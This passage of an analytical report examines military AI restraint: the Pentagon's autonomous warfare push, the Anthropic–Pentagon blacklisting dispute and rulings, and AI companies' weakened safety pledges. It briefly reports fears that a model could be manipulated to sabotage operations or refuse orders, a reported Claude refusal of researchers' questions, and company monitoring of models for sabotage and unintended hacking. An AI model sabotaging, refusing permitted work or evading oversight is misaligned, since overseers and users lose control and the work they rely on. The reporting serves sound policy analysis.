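The Pentagon has built up its capacity for autonomous warfare. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and win the "cost exchange", meaning that an enemy should have to spend more to stop a drone than the United States spent to build it. Ukraine's success with cheap drones is enough to explain that ambition, even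 if every rival tested its weapons scrupulously.

Checks within the Pentagon seem weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once troops were using it. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, some were at an early stage, and one survey of ten projects cannot show that practice has worsened. But the United States promised in its Political Declaration to test systems throughout their service,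 so fielding one without any later checks would come close to a breach.

Congress has moved partly in the other direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, adopted a largely Democratic text that would turn the directive's standard of human judgement into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, the military would keep records of how targets were chosen, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and Liang judged the bill's prospects uncertain. Still, these senators supported restraint without any promise from Beijing or Moscow, which is hard to explain if rivalry alone determines how much restraint countries accept.

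### Did the endorsers loosen their own rules?

Among the endorsers, the pressure is most visible in Britain, which endorsed all three REAIM texts. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, since its adversaries would not accept the same restrictions. Officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

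Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Carns said his view did not conflict with official policy. He may be right, because the policy requires only appropriate involvement, and in some cases the appropriate amount could be none. Britain could therefore loosen its practice without publishing anything new. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that by October a new government had redoubled its ambitions for military AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), a piece for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell how a looser practice had affected civilians.

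Carns spoke three months after the United States declined to endorse the Pathways, but he blamed adversaries, not an ally's exit. That matches the version of the five-state example in which allies worry only about hostile states. The war in Ukraine is a more immediate cause than any summit. Semafor reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. If an army requires human approval for every strike, its jammed drones cannot strike at all, whatever its enemy has promised. Ukraine has endorsed the Pathways, but it can field such drones without breaching the text because the provisions allow human involvement to vary with the context.

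Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes but does not name them, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands or France is among them. Brekelmans told Reuters that the speed at which Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. He did not announce a looser Dutch rule.

The endorsers also started without a common standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares several standards. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the CCW's expert group in September 2025. Australia, which endorsed the Pathways five months later, did not join that statement. Being on the REAIM list is therefore weak evidence of how strict a state's rules are.

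### Which causes fit which changes

The next table rates how well each explanation accounts for each change.

| Explanation | Fewer endorsers | Weaker text | Looser national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind adversaries | Weak, except perhaps for Poland and the Baltic states | Plausible for human control | Strong as a stated motive in the United States and Britain |
| Uncertainty about Washington | Moderate, mainly on delegates' word | Possible | Little evidence |
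| More concrete text | Plausible for small states | Poor, since the omissions were of substance | None |
| American opposition to international rules | Strong for the United States, and others lost a recruiter | Possible | Strong for the United States only |
| Shift of effort to the UN | Weak | None | None |
| Delay and lost momentum | Moderate, through lower turnout | Little evidence | None |

The weaker text is the hardest change to explain. The Pathways omitted the Blueprint's words about human control over the use of force, the kind of promise that exposes an army most when a rival ignores it. Fear of adversaries could explain the omission, but so could a wish to keep the support of the United States, since the hosts were consulting an administration that disliked constraints. If that was the aim, it failed, and the 2026 text had both less content and fewer endorsers than the Blueprint.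 In 2023, by contrast, American diplomats cut the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration and gained dozens of endorsers.

The nuclear omission may have a separate cause. France, Britain and Pakistan had just withheld support from the UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk, and the hosts needed their endorsement more once the two leading states seemed likely to stay out. The published Pathways contains no drafting history, so readers cannot tell from it who asked for either cut, or whether anyone did.

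## What happened when an AI company kept limits on military use?

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can attach conditions to what they sell. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, to drop its conditions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, and in early 2026 the government barred it from military contracts. The dispute tests, inside one country, whether restraint becomes too expensive when competitors are willing to do without it.

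### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. They gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the terms, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor block it.

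That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth made it standard for every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

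Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that a ban on unlawful surveillance is not enough, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons only with present technology, writing that they "may prove critical" to national defence but that current models are too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, and also offered to help it change suppliers if it preferred.

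On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban on contractors had no basis in statute.

### The government's case

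The government's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters, which a supplier's shareholders don't. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he thought a company could still decline to sell for certain uses.

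Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If that was true, the two limits would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do in the short run, and it was refusing them to keep the option of such uses later or to establish that suppliers don't set conditions.

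Michael raised a more practical objection, telling the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Having to call a supplier during an attack would be a serious problem for an officer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use, but granting exceptions in real time would have been such a role, even if the company offered it as a concession.

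The second argument was that a supplier able to influence its own model is a security risk. Michael wrote in a four-page memo on 2 March that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence went against this last claim. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off, and the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before using it.

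Government lawyers then relied on the narrower claim that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral judgements into the next version of Claude. This claim is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell from a model's code how it was trained, tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, and a company that has refused certain uses has a motive to make its model refuse them too. But every AI supplier has the same ability, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its argument therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

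Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI on the same day it blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists two red lines that match Anthropic's and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract wording is less strict than the red lines.

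OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows the military to use its system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 leaves the degree of human judgement open, this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. The day before, Anthropic had turned down compromise wording it was offered. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), a company spokesperson said the wording came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

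| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | None that select and engage targets with no human involved, while models remain unreliable | No independent control of them where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (added on 2 March) |
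| Where the model runs | On the military's systems, out of the company's reach | Only in the cloud |
| How the company can check | It can't | Its own monitoring software and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI argues that the last two rows protect its red lines better than wording does. A model that runs only in a data centre cannot run on board a drone, which is a real limit that Anthropic did not have. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to weapons over a data link. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden this, but OpenAI's contract might not.

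OpenAI also says that the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so a looser directive later would not loosen the agreement. But the published text gives a date for Directive 3000.09 only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. This matters because a revision of the directive is pending.

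OpenAI got closer to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. The first version of its agreement prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that explicitly covers purchased personal data, an example Amodei had used. The word "intentionally" leaves room for data collected by accident. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract.

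Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Elon Musk's xAI began supplying its Grok model for military use around the same time. The contract's exact wording does not appear to be public. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so xAI presumably accepted it, but it is unclear whether the company also obtained exceptions or technical safeguards like OpenAI's.

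The OpenAI deal weakens the argument that a supplier's influence over its model is the danger. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, runs the model on the cloud and can update its filters during the contract, which gives it far more day-to-day control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon could answer that a company that accepted "all lawful purposes" has less reason to abuse that control. The difference between the two suppliers is again the Pentagon's trust, which depended on whether they accepted that principle.

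### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation. The statute behind it covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

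On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

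They feared that Claude might refuse an order during an operation and that this would lead to deaths. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) names two pieces of evidence they relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Both look weaker in the record before Lin. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government one. In the only operational incident the record describes, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

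Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should imply deception, as the words around it do, and that otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike. National Law Review's lawyers similarly say the majority's reading could cover a software company that is merely able to cut off a customer for not paying.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which matters to other suppliers. Lin concluded that the main cause was Anthropic's public criticism. If so, a company that kept the same limits quietly might have escaped punishment. The appeals majority found that the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. The ultimatum supports the majority, because Hegseth demanded a change of terms and did not ask for silence. Lin stressed that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public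 statement, but Hegseth had set that date three days earlier. Her better evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is void. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

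According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record.

### One buyer, several sellers

The dispute looks partly like a race to the bottom. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other suppliers were available, and the replacement accepted looser wording the same day. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". But Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before the talks failed under pressure from the Pentagon, and there is no sign that a competitor had offered fewer restrictions.

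In the models of rival states, a state loosens its rules because an unrestrained rival could hurt it. The main difference in Anthropic's case is that no competitor's conduct endangered the company. A single customer set the terms and then penalised Anthropic for refusing them, using powers that no ordinary buyer has. Unlike a rival in an arms race, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in Anthropic's support.

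A joint refusal by AI companies would also have had less effect than an agreement among states. Two states that fear each other can both gain from a mutual promise. If all the leading AI companies had refused the clause together, the Pentagon would have lost its best alternatives and might have accepted the two limits, but it could also have turned to the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic also kept its limits, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict. It estimated that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet on 19 November it listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Most of its business lay elsewhere, so it could afford to lose one customer. A company that sells mainly to the military could not, and a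 state facing an armed enemy has no similar way to make up for a defeat.

Google's case more closely resembles the rivalry between states, at least in the reasons the company gave. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its published principles, along with one against surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

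Google withdrew a voluntary commitment without any public ultimatum from a customer, and cited international competition, much as a government might. The withdrawal also suited its commercial interests, because the commitment had kept it out of defence contracts that its competitors could bid for. Google's blog post can't show which motive mattered more.

There is less evidence that foreign rivalry drove the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic. Hegseth's post announcing the designation is about who controls the military and mentions no foreign country. OpenAI cited adversaries' use of AI as a reason to supply the Pentagon, and Amodei began his statement with the need to defeat autocratic adversaries. Both companies therefore accepted that falling behind was dangerous, but they disagreed about what the contract should forbid.

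Because these contracts allow whatever is lawful, their limits now depend largely on American law. If Congress passed the Senate committee's text on human judgement, every "all lawful uses" contract would become stricter, including those of companies that never asked for limits. A looser Pentagon directive could weaken the limits in any contract that, like OpenAI's, defers to department policy.

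## How have AI companies' own safety pledges fared under competition?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military contracts, the company published revised general safety rules that dropped its strictest promise, to stop building more powerful AI whenever its safeguards fell behind. No customer had asked for the change. Anthropic's main reason was what its competitors might do, so the change is closer to the problem of restraint between rival armies than the Pentagon dispute is.

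### The promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

Anthropic's policy promised stricter safeguards for models that could do certain dangerous things. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. If a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause its development and release.

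Anthropic hoped that a public rule would force its own teams to finish safeguards on time, and that rivals would copy it in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this copying can happen. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

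These pledges had some success. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its rewritten policy says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such documents. Anthropic also activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

Anthropic has a good record of keeping its policy, but it could also change the policy. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard for that level need not stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who set out to steal a model. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse tests, and that the dangers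 ASL-3 addresses come mostly from users, not from theft by the few employees capable of it. These are fair reasons, but both changes also made the policy easier to keep. Downs and colleagues describe a similar pattern in arms control, where governments comply easily with treaties that they have shaped to suit themselves.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If a rival was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the American government to regulate.

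Williams and Freund found this exception in a footnote, and many people outside the company took the promise as unconditional, some with encouragement from its employees. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

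### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic gave four reasons for the change, including a collective action problem. It says in the policy that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. It argues that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's similar remark to Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

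The other three reasons are in the announcement:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had expected governments to act once the danger was visible, and the American government was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
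- No single company could achieve the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Competition is central to only one of these problems. Even if Anthropic were the only AI company, the tests would be ambiguous and protection against the best-equipped intelligence services would be out of reach. But competition makes both of those problems worse. A company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous will find a pause harder to justify when a rival is three months behind.

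The old policy also gave Anthropic a bad incentive, Williams and Freund explain. The company had a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would require very costly safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning that a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the new policy no longer contained that threshold. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models without waiting for them to cross it.

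The central fear is that others would race ahead of a company that had paused. Anthropic writes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew its promise in advance. It acted on a prediction about its rivals, which nobody can check. The five-state example left out this kind of anticipation, so it probably understates how fragile such promises are.

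Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception later. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse, because the company would have been tempted to play down the added risk from each new model. They prefer an open withdrawal to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. But they also warn that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger in a way that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would not. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the question of whether Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on the old promise.

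### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals for itself. It calls these goals "not hard commitments", though it grades itself on them. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its filters better than all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal in October, nearly three months early.

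Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out two promises to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that are part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by automated research.

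| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions at least match theirs |
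| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is much better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a careless competitor that is as advanced as Anthropic. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic feared this situation in February, and it is likely to arise, since Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

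Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors are careful also lapses easily. It applies only when there is strong evidence that every company near the frontier is careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic even if all the others are strict. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are careful, and in that case it has no obligation to delay. A rival that wants Anthropic to be bound must therefore prove its own good conduct, which gives careful companies a reason to be open.

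These clauses may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based the finding on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

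METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, where the threshold is 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". A promise is hard to enforce when the best estimate is so close to the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold in April and July, and commented that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

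### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

Both of Anthropic's main American competitors had allowed for rivals' behaviour in their safety pledges before February 2026. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

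Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant companies adopt them. It recommended these safeguards to the industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's clause offers the best protection against a race to the bottom because it requires the company to stay stricter than the rival it is responding to. If every company promised this, no two could undercut each other, and standards could fall only towards those of a careless company that had made no such promise. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such limit, so two companies could each cite the other's lax standards to justify weakening their own. OpenAI also committed to wait until a rival had acted, whereas Anthropic rewrote its rules because a rival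 might act. All these clauses have the same weakness, because each company judges for itself whether the condition has been met.

### How well did companies keep their 2023 promises?

AI companies have also made promises outside their safety frameworks. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

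In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over 50 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

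A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge, because the researchers scored what companies disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The study also couldn't show whether competition lowered the scores. It does show that two years after the companies made a public pledge to the White House, outsiders could not tell whether most of them were securing their model weights, one of the most important parts of the pledge.

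### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators with access like that of employees, that democratic governments work with industry to set the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) supported the call, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

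A company gives up very little by supporting such a call. The embedded evaluators were the only part of his plan that Amodei adopted at once, regardless of what others did. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. METR spent 11 weeks that autumn studying the company from the inside and found that its models' scores had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI assistance with research. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. None of this breaks a promise, since Amodei had called for everyone to slow down together, but a company planning for a long slowdown would probably have been more cautious.

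Companies also faced a legal obstacle that states don't. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law aims to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look like that, whatever the motive. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. The suit gives company lawyers a reason to prefer steps that each company takes alone, whatever its outcome.

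### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its own models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside evaluator check it too, and put a board committee in charge of all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints most of the text, in which the signatories commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

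The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

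The accord fell well short of the September call because its signatories set no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As with REAIM's Pathways, competitors could sign together because a promise to supervise themselves required so little of them. The exception to self-supervision is the use of outside evaluators, where the companies went further than the states, since none of the REAIM texts provides for inspection. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, dated 16 November, are a step towards keeping that part of the accord.

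Whether a company has hired an assessor is easy to check, but what the assessor may see and publish matters more. METR's work at Anthropic shows how competition limits both access and publication. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

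Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk. The argument is reasonable, and it shows why verification is difficult, since the evidence that would reassure rivals may also help them compete.

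### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as humans intend. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work was still unsatisfactory in January.

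Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens had already moved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

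In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as a sign that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would not slow down on its own. In November, Anthropic did slow down, at least a little, though no rival had promised to do the same.

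People disagree about how much the delay hurts a company's competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of the lead.

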